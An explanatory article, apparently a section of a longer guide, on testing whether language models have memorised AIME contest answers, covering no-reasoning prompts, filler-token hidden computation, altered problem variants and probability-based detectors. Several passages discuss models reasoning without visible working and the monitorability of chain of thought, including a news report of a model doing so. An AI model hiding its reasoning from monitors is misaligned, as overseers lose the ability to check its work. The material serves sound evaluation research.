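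If a frontier model completed a problem exactly from its opening words, that would be strong evidence that it had seen the problem, but would not show that it needed its memory to solve it. Frontier models may well be able to recite more problems than the small models tested so far. Given the first 60% of each AIME 2024 problem, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed 5, 7 and 10 problems exactly, respectively.

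A failed completion is much less informative than a successful one. A model that has memorised only a problem's answer can't reproduce its wording, and the opening words may not include the numbers that the model associates with the answer.

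## Asking for the answer with no reasoning

A tester can check for answer recall more directly by asking for the final answer with no reasoning. The prompt tells the model to reply at once with a number, and the tester rejects any reply that contains working. The share of correct replies is the model's no-reasoning accuracy. The Claude Sonnet model that answered two AIME 2025 problems in about 10 tokens each met roughly these conditions by accident.

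The test needs only an ordinary chat interface, so researchers can run it on closed frontier models. Like a low-effort setting, it also lowers near-perfect scores, which makes the effect of memory easier to detect.

### What accuracy should look like without memory

The test assumes that a model that has not memorised a set of problems will solve the hard ones less often than the easy ones. Harder problems usually take more steps, and a model can do only a limited number of steps before the first token of its answer. Recalling a stored answer, however, takes no more computation for problem 15 than for problem 1. If accuracy stays high as the problems get harder, memorisation is the likely reason.

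Researchers often describe the expected decline with a logistic curve. Let *t* be the time a person needs for a problem, *h* the value of *t* at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* the steepness of the decline:

*accuracy without memory = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

With a share *m* of the answers memorised, as in the before/after comparison, this becomes:

*accuracy with memory = m + (1 − m) / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

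The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical model with *h* = 3.5 minutes and *b* = 1. The AIME allows an average of 12 minutes per problem.

| Time a person needs | No answers memorised | 80% of answers memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 78% | 96% |
| 3.5 minutes | 50% | 90% |
| 12 minutes | 23% | 85% |
| 30 minutes | 10% | 82% |

Accuracy drops by 68 percentage points from the easiest problems to the hardest if the model has memorised none of the answers, but by only 14 if it has memorised 80% of them. A tester with a few hundred problems and rough difficulty ratings could easily miss the smaller drop.

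### Claude Opus 4.5 on old and obscure problems

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was looking for problems that models had not memorised. He tried past AIME papers, past AMC papers and the MATH benchmark (Greenblatt 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*). Claude Opus 4.5 got 80–90% of these problems right with no chain of thought, and its success rate was unrelated to their difficulty. Greenblatt concluded that all three sources were strongly contaminated.

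He then put together 907 problems that the model was less likely to know. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS (a US middle-school contest), about 250 from little-known Hungarian school contests, and about 40 from the latest HMMT, which took place after the model's training cutoff. Opus 4.5 got 45.2% of them right, and its accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder. When he let it reason for up to 12,000 tokens, it got 90.6%.

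Before each question, Greenblatt showed the model ten other problems, each followed only by its answer. He told the model to give "just the numerical answer, nothing else". For Claude models, he also started the reply with the word "Answer:", so that the model had to continue with the number. This wasn't possible with other developers' models, so he put the word at the end of the question instead.

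The difference between the two scores is even stronger evidence of memorisation than the missing decline. AIME problems are much harder than most MATHCOUNTS problems, so a model that hadn't memorised the answers should have scored well below 45% on them. If Opus 4.5 could solve 23% of AIME problems without reasoning, as in the 12-minute row of the table, and its AIME score was 85%, the middle of the reported range, it would have memorised about 80% of the answers. Even if it could solve 45%, the figure would be about 73%.

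These estimates assume that the AIME score is typical of the three sources, but a result from Vals AI suggests that it may not be, at least for recent exams. With extended thinking off, Opus 4.5 scored only 77% on the 2024 and 2025 exams, even though it could still write some working. If it could recall 80–90% of those answers outright, it should have done at least that well. It may recall answers from older exams better, because more copies of them have accumulated online, or the 80–90% may reflect higher scores on MATH and the AMC. Written working could also lead a model away from an answer it would have recalled. A breakdown of AIME results by year would help to decide between these explanations, but Greenblatt does not give one.

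The difficulty ratings are another weak point, because Opus 4.5 produced them itself. Greenblatt asked it to rate each problem from 1 to 10, with 5 for a mid-range AMC problem and 8 for a typical AIME problem, and to estimate how long a typical AIME qualifier would take. Inaccurate ratings can hide a real decline. However, there was a clear decline on the 907 problems with the same rating method, so the ratings contain useful information. They may be less useful within the AIME, where most problems should get similar ratings near the top of the scale.

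A model might also rate a problem as easy because it remembers the solution. It would then be more accurate on the problems it rated as easy, so this bias would make accuracy decline with rated difficulty even if there were no real decline. The bias therefore can't explain why Greenblatt found no decline.

The 907 problems are not all true negatives either. Greenblatt guesses that most of them were in the pretraining data, but usually without the answers beside them. If some answers leaked, the 45.2% is too high and the true contrast with the AIME is larger. Only the 40 or so HMMT problems came after the cutoff. He saw no large differences between sources at the same difficulty, but the margin of error on 40 problems is about 15 points.

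Opus 4.5 has very probably memorised many answers from past contests. But this may do little to raise its AIME scores when it reasons, as the nearly equal 2025 and 2026 scores of Opus 4.6 suggest.

### Computation that the model doesn't write down

A model that gives the right answer immediately may have solved the problem in the computation it does before writing anything. Greenblatt's post mainly presents evidence that recent models can do more of this than researchers had thought.

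He added meaningless text between the problem and the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the 907 problems from 45.2% to 51.0%. Rows of dots, placeholder Latin, and giving the problem five times in a row all worked about as well. A model does some computation at every token it reads, and later tokens can use the results from earlier ones, so extra tokens let it do more computation. But the number of layers in the network still limits how many steps it can do one after another.

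Repeating a contest problem might also help a model remember it, so Greenblatt ran the same comparison on arithmetic expressions that a program generated from random integers. No model could have memorised these. The table gives no-reasoning accuracy for six of the models he tested.

| | Contest problems, shown once | Contest problems, shown five times | Arithmetic, shown once | Arithmetic, shown ten times |
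|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 43.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% | 15.0% | 14.3% |

Opus 4.5 gained 13 points on arithmetic when the prompt repeated the expression ten times, and the two Gemini models gained more. A reader of the post suggested that longer prompts might signal that a correct answer mattered more. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then leaving it out. Accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as with the ordinary prompt, so the extra tokens themselves must have produced the gains.

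The Qwen model was about twice as accurate on the contest problems as on the arithmetic, whereas GPT-5.2 did about equally well on both. Exposure to contest problems could explain this, but the Qwen model may just be worse at mental arithmetic.

Hidden computation is therefore real, but it doesn't explain the 80–90% scores on past contests. Opus 4.5 could do the same computation on the 907 easier problems, yet it got only about half of them right, even with filler. Without a comparison on unfamiliar problems, a tester can't tell how much of a high score could come from hidden computation.

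Filler could also help to distinguish recall from computation on the AIME itself. If a model computes its answers, extra tokens should raise its accuracy, while a recalled answer should need no extra tokens. Testers can compare results on each problem with and without filler, which makes small differences easier to detect. Greenblatt doesn't report this comparison for past AIME problems. Testers would also need to check how filler affects the model on new problems, because it can lower accuracy, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro on arithmetic (from 53.2% to 31.8%).

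### A wrong derivation that ends in the right answer

The best-known suspicious AIME answer comes from the same model, and Anthropic printed it in full in the Opus 4.5 system card. The problem asks for the probability that a randomly chosen subset of the positive divisors of 2025 is nonempty and that the least common multiple of its elements is 2025. The required answer is *m* + *n*, where *m*/*n* is this probability in lowest terms.

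The problem is number 7 on the 2025 AIME II (AoPS Wiki, *2025 AIME II Problems/Problem 7*). The exam took place before the model's training cutoff, and Balunovic and colleagues found something similar online for eight of that year's problems, including this one.

Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. The least common multiple is 2025 exactly when the subset contains a multiple of 81 and a multiple of 25. Twelve divisors are not multiples of 81, ten are not multiples of 25, and eight are multiples of neither. The number of suitable subsets is therefore:

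*2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904*

The probability is 27,904/32,768 = 109/128, and the answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

Opus 4.5 did almost the same calculation. It swapped the explanations for 2¹² and 2¹⁰, which doesn't affect the total, and it correctly reached 27,904. It then subtracted 1 for the empty set, although the calculation had already excluded it. This left 27,903/32,768, which the model correctly found to be in lowest terms. In the last line it gave the sum of 27,903 and 32,768 as 237, when the actual sum is 60,671.

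Anthropic says the jump to the correct answer suggests memorisation. No step in the final part of the text leads to 237. The number was also easy to find online, where AoPS Wiki has three worked solutions that end in it, one using the same method as the model. Anthropic later found AIME material in its training data, which makes recall even more plausible.

But the model may also have computed 237 internally and written a faulty account of how it got there. It already had the correct count on the page. Dividing the count and the total by 2⁸ leaves only small numbers:

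*2⁷ − 2⁴ − 2² + 1 = 109 and 2⁷ = 128*

The model wrote several more lines before answering, and Greenblatt's experiments show that it can use even meaningless tokens for computation. A model familiar with the AIME could also have learned that 60,671 is impossible, because answers never exceed 999. As with correct answers from unfinished runs, the correct final answer doesn't show how the model got it.

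Recall is still the simpler explanation, because it requires only a link between a distinctive problem and its answer. A hidden calculation would have had to continue from 27,904 while the model was writing about 27,903, and then override the written result. But a single transcript, which Anthropic picked out because it looked suspicious, can't rule out a hidden calculation.

A tester could learn more by giving Opus 4.5 the problem alone many times, requiring an immediate answer and counting how often it replies 237. A high rate would suggest recall if the model usually fails on unfamiliar problems of similar difficulty. The tester could also supply the model's own working with a wrong count in place of 27,904 and ask for the answer. If the model still replied 237, it could not have taken the answer from the written count, but it might have solved the problem again from the beginning. Replacing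 2025 with another number, so that the memorised answer becomes wrong, would better distinguish recall from solving the problem again.

### How much newer models can solve at once

The strength of this evidence depends on how hard a problem a model can solve without reasoning in writing. Redwood Research and its partners measured this in June 2026 in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and prevented the models from writing out their reasoning. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rate. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon, *h* in the formula above.

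GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes of human time. The horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues took the human times from existing data where they could and ran small trials for some other benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest.

A second measure of difficulty was the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini used in a successful attempt, out of eight attempts at each problem. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens. AIME problems generally seem to need far more, since Opus 4.5 used an average of nearly 18,000 tokens per problem, though that figure comes from a different model and is not a minimum.

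Ward and colleagues respond to the objection that they might be measuring memorisation. They accept that some of their questions test factual recall, but they think the overall figure tracks reasoning well, if imperfectly, because many questions depend heavily on reasoning. This is reasonable for a broad average, but it doesn't address leaked answers to the reasoning questions, which would make the horizon look too long.

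Ward and colleagues found that models without a chain of thought rarely solved questions that o3-mini had failed with reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, because models that had memorised many answers should have solved some of those questions, unless o3-mini had memorised the same answers. They also keep their datasets private so that future models don't train on them.

With a three-minute horizon and the same steepness as in the earlier table, GPT-5.5 would solve about 20% of 12-minute problems without reasoning. A score of 80–90% on old AIME papers would therefore still be strong evidence of memorisation. Ward and colleagues consider their horizons a lower bound, since answering without reasoning is an unusual task for models trained to reason, but the true horizon would have to be many times longer to explain such a score.

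OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may have reached that level. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, says that Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. The trend that Ward and colleagues found would not reach 25 minutes until 2030. The two studies used different problems, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

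Changes in the design and training of newer models may explain the jump. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped". A looped model passes its intermediate results through some of the same layers more than once, so it can do more steps in a row before it writes a token. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some changes in architecture, and pretraining that makes a model better at predicting text, improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Safety researchers had already noticed that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reported in September in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

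If Astra's horizon is 40 minutes, the same curve predicts that it would solve about 77% of 12-minute problems without having memorised any. A high no-reasoning score on old AIME papers would then be weak evidence of memorisation. The before/after gap would also shrink, as it does at higher reasoning effort. If a model has memorised a third of the older exam, and its no-reasoning accuracy on problems it hasn't memorised rises from 20% to 77%, the expected gap falls from 27 points to 8, but the margin of error falls only from about 23 points to 20.

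Testers could interpret results more easily if developers disclosed how much hidden computation their models' designs allow. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure based on the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through readable text. Until such figures are available, testers have to estimate the limit from problems the model can't have seen.

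### Running the test

These studies measured how capable newer models are and did not compare old AIME exams with new ones. For a model whose training cutoff falls between the 2025 and 2026 exams, a tester could make that comparison as follows.

1. Collect the 30 problems from each exam, along with a few hundred problems from obscure contests and some freshly generated arithmetic. The 2026 exam provides true negatives, apart from any problems that were online earlier in a similar form. The larger sets show how quickly the model's accuracy falls with difficulty.
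2. Turn off extended reasoning and all tools. Check the token count of each reply, because some models reason in text that the user doesn't see. If reasoning can't be turned off, the test isn't valid for that model.
3. Show the same ten example problems, with bare answers, before every AIME question. They should not come from either exam. Then give an instruction such as this one:

> Reply with the final integer only, in the form "Answer: 70". Do not write any working or explanation.

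4. Ask each question at least ten times, and record every reply, including those that break the format. Averages over problems are the right basis for the margin of error, as in the comparison with full reasoning.
5. Group the AIME problems by their position in the paper (1–5, 6–10 and 11–15). This gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the tested model. Students' success rates on each problem would be better still. Some sites publish their own ratings, such as LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2025 AIME II Problem 7*, which gives the divisors problem 2510.
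6. Repeat the whole test with 300 numbers of filler after each problem, and compare the change in accuracy on the old exam, the new exam and the arithmetic.

The strongest evidence of memorisation from this test would be a high score on problems 11–15 of the 2025 exam and a near-zero score on problems 11–15 of the 2026 exam. If scores fell similarly on both exams as the problems got harder, that would suggest the model solves what it can and recalls little. If it does well even on the late problems of both exams, it can probably solve them without writing out its reasoning, and the test provides little evidence about its memory.

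A tester can check whether the 2025 exam was easier by running an older model whose training data ended before both exams. If that model shows the same gap in scores, memorisation isn't the cause. But older models solve few AIME problems without reasoning, and a tester could learn almost nothing about which exam was harder from two scores near zero.

A model that scores low on the old exam when it must answer without reasoning may still have memorised something from it. It may remember the key step of a published solution but need to write out the calculation that follows. It may also recall an answer only after writing the first lines of a familiar solution, which this test doesn't allow.

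## Changing the problem and asking again

If a model has memorised that a problem's answer is 237, it may still give 237 after someone changes the problem so that the answer is 117. Testers can check for this by giving the model both the original problem and a deliberately altered version, or variant. Because they compare each variant with its own original, they don't need two years' exams to be equally hard, but they do need each variant to be as hard as its original.

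### Three kinds of variant

A reworded variant states the same problem in different words, so the answer stays the same. A renumbered variant has new numbers, so the same method leads to a new answer. A method-breaking variant has a new condition under which the original solution no longer works.

The divisor problem from the 2025 AIME II, to which Claude Opus 4.5 gave the suspicious answer 237, can illustrate all three. It asks for the probability *m*/*n* that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 is nonempty and has a least common multiple of 2025. The answer is *m* + *n*.

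| Version | Correct answer | What a reply of 237 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with 2025 | 237 | Recall or working |
| Same problem in other words | 237 | Recall or working |
| 784 instead of 2025 | 237 | Recall or working |
| 675 instead of 2025 | 117 | Recall |
| "The sum of its elements is odd" instead of the condition on the least common multiple | 3 | Recall, or the old method used out of habit |

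Rewording a problem tests whether a model depends on the exact text. If the model solves the original but fails the reworded version, the original wording probably helped it. A model that solves both may still have memorised the answer.

Changing a number in a problem isn't enough to test for memorisation if the answer stays the same. Replacing 2025 with 784, for example, leaves the answer at 237. Because 2025 = 3⁴ × 5² and 784 = 2⁴ × 7² have the same pattern of exponents, every count in the solution is the same.

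In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by making "+" mean multiplication. Some answers stay the same under the new rules, as 2 + 2 is still 4 in this example. GPT-5 got 19.8% of the answers right before seeing any examples of the new rules, because about a fifth of the answers happened not to change. With those questions removed, no model scored above 0.4% before seeing examples.

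Replacing 2025 with 675 does change the answer. Since 675 = 3³ × 5², it has 12 divisors, which form 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. Nine divisors are not multiples of 27, eight are not multiples of 25, and six are multiples of neither. The number of suitable subsets is therefore:

*2¹² − 2⁹ − 2⁸ + 2⁶ = 3,392*

The probability is 3,392/4,096 = 53/64, and the answer is 53 + 64 = 117.

A model that answers 237 here is recalling the original, since a calculation error would give 237 only by coincidence. A model that answers 117 can do the problem, though it may also remember the original. Any other answer shows only that the model failed. A frontier model that reasons at length should get 117 easily, so this variant is more informative when the model has to answer immediately.

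In the last version, the new condition makes the problem much easier. All 15 divisors of 2025 are odd, so the sum is odd exactly when the subset has an odd number of elements. Half of all subsets do, so the probability is 1/2 and the answer is 3. A model that starts counting multiples of 81 and 25 has recognised the old problem but missed the new condition.

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), which uses problems from a mathematics contest for AI systems, includes variants that can't be solved because a premise is missing, to test whether models notice. Its other changes include renaming variables and adding irrelevant but plausible information.

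### Earlier work on other benchmarks

GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, is a well-known early example of renumbering. They wrote 100 templates based on GSM8K's school word problems, and each template produces many problems with different details. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Mirzadeh's team argued that models' apparent mathematical reasoning may come from matching training data.

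Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, extended the idea to solution methods. They took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and wrote two variants of each, a simple one as a control and a hard one that needs a different method. Every model did worse on the hard variants. Many errors came from models using a technique learned in training without checking whether it still applied.

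Showing the model the original problem and its solution could make this worse, so a solution in the prompt can mislead a model in much the same way as a memorised one.

Rewording alone has produced less consistent results. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. Accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points on average, but GPT-4o's rose by 8.9. GPT-4o had written the new wording, which may have helped it, and with 100 questions some of these changes could be due to chance.

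### Renumbered AIME problems

In *VeRA*, the largest study of AIME variants, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write three things for each problem: a template with gaps for the numbers, a generator that fills the gaps with suitable values, and a program that calculates the answer. The program had to produce the original answer when given the original numbers.

One 2024 problem, for example, is to find the product of two sides of a triangle, given the radii *R* and *r* of the circles around and inside it. Under the problem's conditions the product is 6*Rr*, so the original radii of 13 and 6 give 468. Changing the radii to 14 and 5 changes the answer to 420.

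Cheng and colleagues used two variants of each problem, or 60 variants per exam year, and gave each of 16 models five attempts at every original and variant. The table shows the average and the results for five of the models.

| | AIME 2024 originals | AIME 2024 variants | AIME 2025 originals | AIME 2025 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 81.3% | 90.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (high effort) | 92.0% | 75.3% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
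| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 92.0% | 79.0% | 90.0% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 84.0% | 74.0% | 78.7% | 68.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 84.7% | 55.7% | 76.7% | 57.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 84.5% | 70.3% | 79.2% | 72.1% |

All 16 models did worse on the variants in both years. The average drop was 14.2 points for 2024 and 7.1 for 2025. Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger drop for 2024 to those problems having been in circulation longer. They got a similar pattern when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variants instead of GPT-5.

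If memorised answers caused the whole drop, the variant score measures what a model can do without them, so the formula for the before/after gap also applies here. The models would then have memorised, on average, about 48% of the 2024 answers and 25% of the 2025 answers. These are rough upper estimates, because anything else that makes the variants harder inflates them.

The margin of error is also larger than the 95% interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points that Cheng and colleagues give for the 2024 drop. That interval accounts for differences between models but not for the choice of problems, which matters because a 14-point drop is about four problems out of 30.

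An earlier study, *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025), found the opposite order. It used templates written by hand for 24 of the AIME 2024 problems and 25 of the AIME 2025 problems, with up to five variants each. The four strongest models it tested, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and o4-mini, lost 2.8 to 4.8 points on the 2024 exam and 6.3 to 6.9 on the 2025 exam. If familiarity were the main cause, these models should have lost more on the older exam.

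The two studies used different models and different numbers, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But the disagreement makes it risky to treat the size of a drop as a measure of how long a problem has been online.

Yao and colleagues report much larger headline drops, averaging 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. These are relative drops for six small models, scored under a strict rule that credits a problem only if the model solves every variant. This rule lowers scores even without memorisation. For example, a model that solves each of five variants 80% of the time, independently, solves all five only 33% of the time.

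Light-R1-7B-DS, one of the six, scored 40.8% on the original 2024 exam and 23.8% under the strict rule. It averaged 40.6% over all the variants, almost the same as on the originals.

### When the familiar solution is wrong

Changes that make the original solution method fail have produced the largest drops in scores on AIME problems. For *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) started from the 90 problems of the 2022–2024 exams. GPT-4o-mini proposed five changes to each problem, o4-mini filtered the results, and a person with mathematical training checked what remained. Of the 450 altered problems, 34 passed both checks. Qwen3-32B scored 72.8% on original AIME problems and 29.6% on the altered ones.

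In one altered problem, *z* is a positive real number, but models treated it as a complex number with absolute value 4. The original appears to be the AIME 2024 problem that Qwen2.5-7B completed from its opening words. If the altered version keeps the absolute value of 4, *z* can only be 4, and the real part of the expression is 75 × 4 + 96/4 = 324. A model that follows the published solution gets 540.

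More reasoning made this worse. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B scored 43.4% on the altered problems. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues cut the model's reasoning off after 2,000 tokens, and it scored 51.5% on the altered problems but only 28.7% on the originals. In some cases, the model seems to have started with the right approach and then drifted towards the familiar solution.

A model may also treat an unusual condition as a typo and answer the question the user seems to have meant. That would be reasonable rather than a failure of reasoning. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), which reports average drops of over 50% on subtly altered elementary problems, raises this concern and describes a prompt to test it, which states that the problem is correct and tells the model to answer it exactly as written.

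Jang and colleagues tried similar hints on the altered AIME problems, and Qwen3-32B's score rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.6%, still far below its 72.8% on the originals. Part of the drop may therefore come from the model treating the alterations as typing mistakes. This is itself a sign of familiarity, because a model has little reason to treat part of a valid problem as a mistake unless its training leads it to predict something else there.

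These results are better evidence that models recognise familiar problems than that they remember answers. A model could get 540 by working through the old solution correctly. The altered problems may also be flawed, since o4-mini, which helped check them, solved only 19.1%.

### Are the variants really as hard?

Contest writers choose numbers that make a problem work out neatly, and new numbers can make it longer or harder. Cheng and colleagues describe two failures that show how difficult it is to judge whether this is why a model fails a changed problem. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 solved a problem about placing chips on a 5 × 5 grid but failed on a 1 × 2 grid, which it treated as 2 × 2. The smaller grid is too simple for added difficulty to explain the error, so the model was probably repeating a habit from the original.

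In the other case, Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed on a version with a 12-sided polygon. The octagon requires cases with up to four corners of one colour, and the larger polygon up to six. Gemini handled the first four correctly and went wrong at five. Cheng and colleagues think it was following the structure of the original solution, but the new problem is also harder for someone who has never seen the octagon problem.

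The correct answer to the polygon variant is 2,595, which is too large for an AIME answer, so a model trained on AIME problems might be less likely to give it. Some variants may also be in another language, since Cheng and colleagues' method can change a problem's language as well as its numbers.

To check for faulty problems, six people with doctorates in science or technical subjects solved Cheng and colleagues' AIME and Beyond-AIME variants without seeing the program's code. The team accepted every variant, so wrong answer keys can't explain the drop. The team also produced 2,299 variants with a changed calculation, and auditors at first accepted only 75% of them. Some of the rejected problems had wrong answers, and others could be read in two ways.

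A variant may be a correct problem but easier or harder than the original. Cheng and colleagues found that their edits to the 2024 and 2025 exams were of similar size, but they acknowledge that this doesn't measure difficulty. A tester could compare difficulty by giving the original to one group of students and the variant to another, provided that neither group had seen the original. A tester could also use a model whose training data ended before the exam.

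Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a contamination check that relied on the company's own judgement of difficulty. The check used CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from research papers, rather than the AIME. Staff had found most of the question-answer pairs in the training data, so they manually rewrote questions or changed images to make 100 variants with new answers. For example, a question about the second-highest line in a chart might become one about the second-lowest.

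Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the CharXiv variants than on the original questions. Anthropic concluded that memorisation had contributed little to the CharXiv scores. This is good evidence against a large effect, but since models from three different companies all improved, the variants may have been slightly easier, which could have hidden a small benefit from memorisation. Anthropic left out its results on another test, MMMU-Pro, partly because too few MMMU-Pro questions allowed equally hard variants.

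### Altering fresh problems in the same way

A better control is to make the same changes to problems the model hasn't seen. Any drop on those problems comes from the changes themselves, and the tester can subtract it:

*excess drop = (old originals − old variants) − (new originals − new variants)*

Suppose a model's training cutoff falls between the 2025 and 2026 exams, and changing the numbers in the problems lowers its score from 95% to 85% on the 2025 exam and from 90% to 86% on the 2026 exam. The 4-point drop on the 2026 exam is roughly how much difficulty the new numbers added, which leaves an excess drop of 6 points on the 2025 exam. But with 30 problems from each year, 6 points is less than two problems and could easily be due to chance.

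Cheng and colleagues propose this kind of control but didn't run it. They instead used GSM8K and Beyond-AIME (a less widely used set of 100 harder problems). Renumbering had almost no effect on either. The average score rose by 0.35 points on GSM8K and fell by 1.04 on Beyond-AIME. On AIME 2024, it fell by 13.2 points more than on Beyond-AIME.

This makes it unlikely that the method just produces harder problems. Beyond-AIME isn't a perfect match for the AIME, though. Every AIME problem had a working template, but GPT-5 failed to produce one for 11 Beyond-AIME problems, so the set reused the originals. The control therefore has no renumbered versions of problems that are hard to renumber.

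### Memory or fragile reasoning

Even with a good control, a drop in accuracy may not come from memorised answers, because models can be generally bad at coping with small complications. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2025 and GSM8K falls roughly linearly as disturbances to the problems increase, and that disturbances containing numbers reduce accuracy more. A model that had memorised nothing could show this pattern, because each complication is another chance to make a mistake.

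Wrong answers can help separate the two explanations. A model that gives a variety of wrong numbers for the 675 version is bad at the calculation, while one that keeps replying 237 is recalling the original answer. Testers should therefore record how many answers are wrong and how many of those match the original answer.

*ReverseMath* (2026) tests models on problems rewritten to ask for a different quantity. Models sometimes gave the original answer, though less often on newer tests such as AIME 2025 than on MATH-500 and problems based on GSM8K. In one printed response, a model reached the correct answer, −1, rejected it because it was negative, and wrote that 100 − |−1| equals 20. The result should be 99, but 20 was the answer to the original problem. Rewriting a problem this way often makes its old answer one of the given numbers, so a model may sometimes have copied the number from the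 prompt instead of recalling it.

High scores on variants are also limited evidence. Balunovic and colleagues object that altered problems still depend on the same reasoning patterns as the originals, so altering them doesn't fully remove contamination. They are right, especially about renumbered problems. A model that has studied a published solution to the divisor problem can apply the same steps to 675 and get 117, so its success is weak evidence that it can solve problems whose method it has never seen.

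## Looking for traces in token probabilities and internal activity

Training a language model on a text raises the probability it assigns to that text's tokens, so it should assign higher probabilities to the tokens of a problem from its training data than to those of a similar problem that wasn't in the data. Several methods test for this difference without requiring the model to recite or solve anything, so they could in principle work even on models that solve every AIME problem.

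The basic measure is the average log-probability of the tokens *x*₁, …, *xₙ* in a text:

*average log-probability = (1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)*

A log-probability score is never positive, and values closer to zero mean that the model gave the tokens higher probabilities. To calculate the score, a tester supplies a text and needs the model's probability for each token in it. Anyone can get these probabilities from an open model, whose parameters are published, but the developer of a closed model may provide only the model's written output. Methods that read a model's internal activity need the parameters themselves.

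### The least likely tokens

Many tokens in an AIME problem reveal nothing about exposure. After "relatively prime positive", any model that knows the contest will expect "integers". The numbers are much harder to predict. Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore averages over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If *E* is the set of those tokens, then:

*Min-K% = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E*

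In a text of ten tokens with K = 20, *E* contains two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001, the score is (ln 0.02 + ln 0.001)/2, or −5.4. If training on the text had raised the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.1, the score would be −2.0.

A text can also score high just because it is easy to predict. Some related methods correct for this by comparing the score with how much the text can be compressed, or with another model's score on the same text.

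Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen seen text than to a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. Many of the high AUCs come from tests where the seen texts are older than the unseen ones and differ in topic and style. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) describes a classifier that sorted the texts in one such collection, WikiMIA, with 86% accuracy without using anything computed by the model under test.

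When the two groups of texts match, the detectors do little better than guessing. Braun cites an experiment in which Min-K% reached AUCs of 47.5% and 49.6% on a model whose developers deliberately trained it on one copy of some medical questions and two copies of some common-sense questions. He also cites a study of Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, in which several such detectors barely beat chance. According to the study, this is because the models saw most texts only about once, among a vast number of others, and many "unseen" texts had near-duplicates in the training data.

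Comparing Min-K% scores on two years' AIMEs carries the same risk. The exams share a format, but contest writers like to use the current year, as in the problem about the divisors of 2025. A number like that can change the score even if the model has never seen the problem. A tester could check for this with a model trained before both exams.

### Published order against shuffled orders

Oren and colleagues avoided the need for matched texts by using the same problems twice. Their 2023 test measures the probability that a model gives to a whole dataset in its published order, then repeats the measurement with the items shuffled. If the order is arbitrary, only a model that has seen the file should give the published order an unusually high probability. With *S* shuffles, of which *H* are at least as probable as the published order, the p-value is:

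*p = (1 + H) / (1 + S)*

If none of 99 shuffles is as probable as the published order, *p* is 0.01.

This test is poorly suited to the AIME because the exam's problems run roughly from easy to hard. A model that has read many other AIMEs might give that order a higher probability even on an exam it has never seen, which would produce a false positive.

The test can also miss memorisation. A model could have memorised all 30 problems from separate pages and forum threads without seeing them in order. Even if it trained on the full papers, each paper has only 14 places where one problem follows another, so a preference for the original order would be hard to detect.

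### Adding examples and measuring confidence

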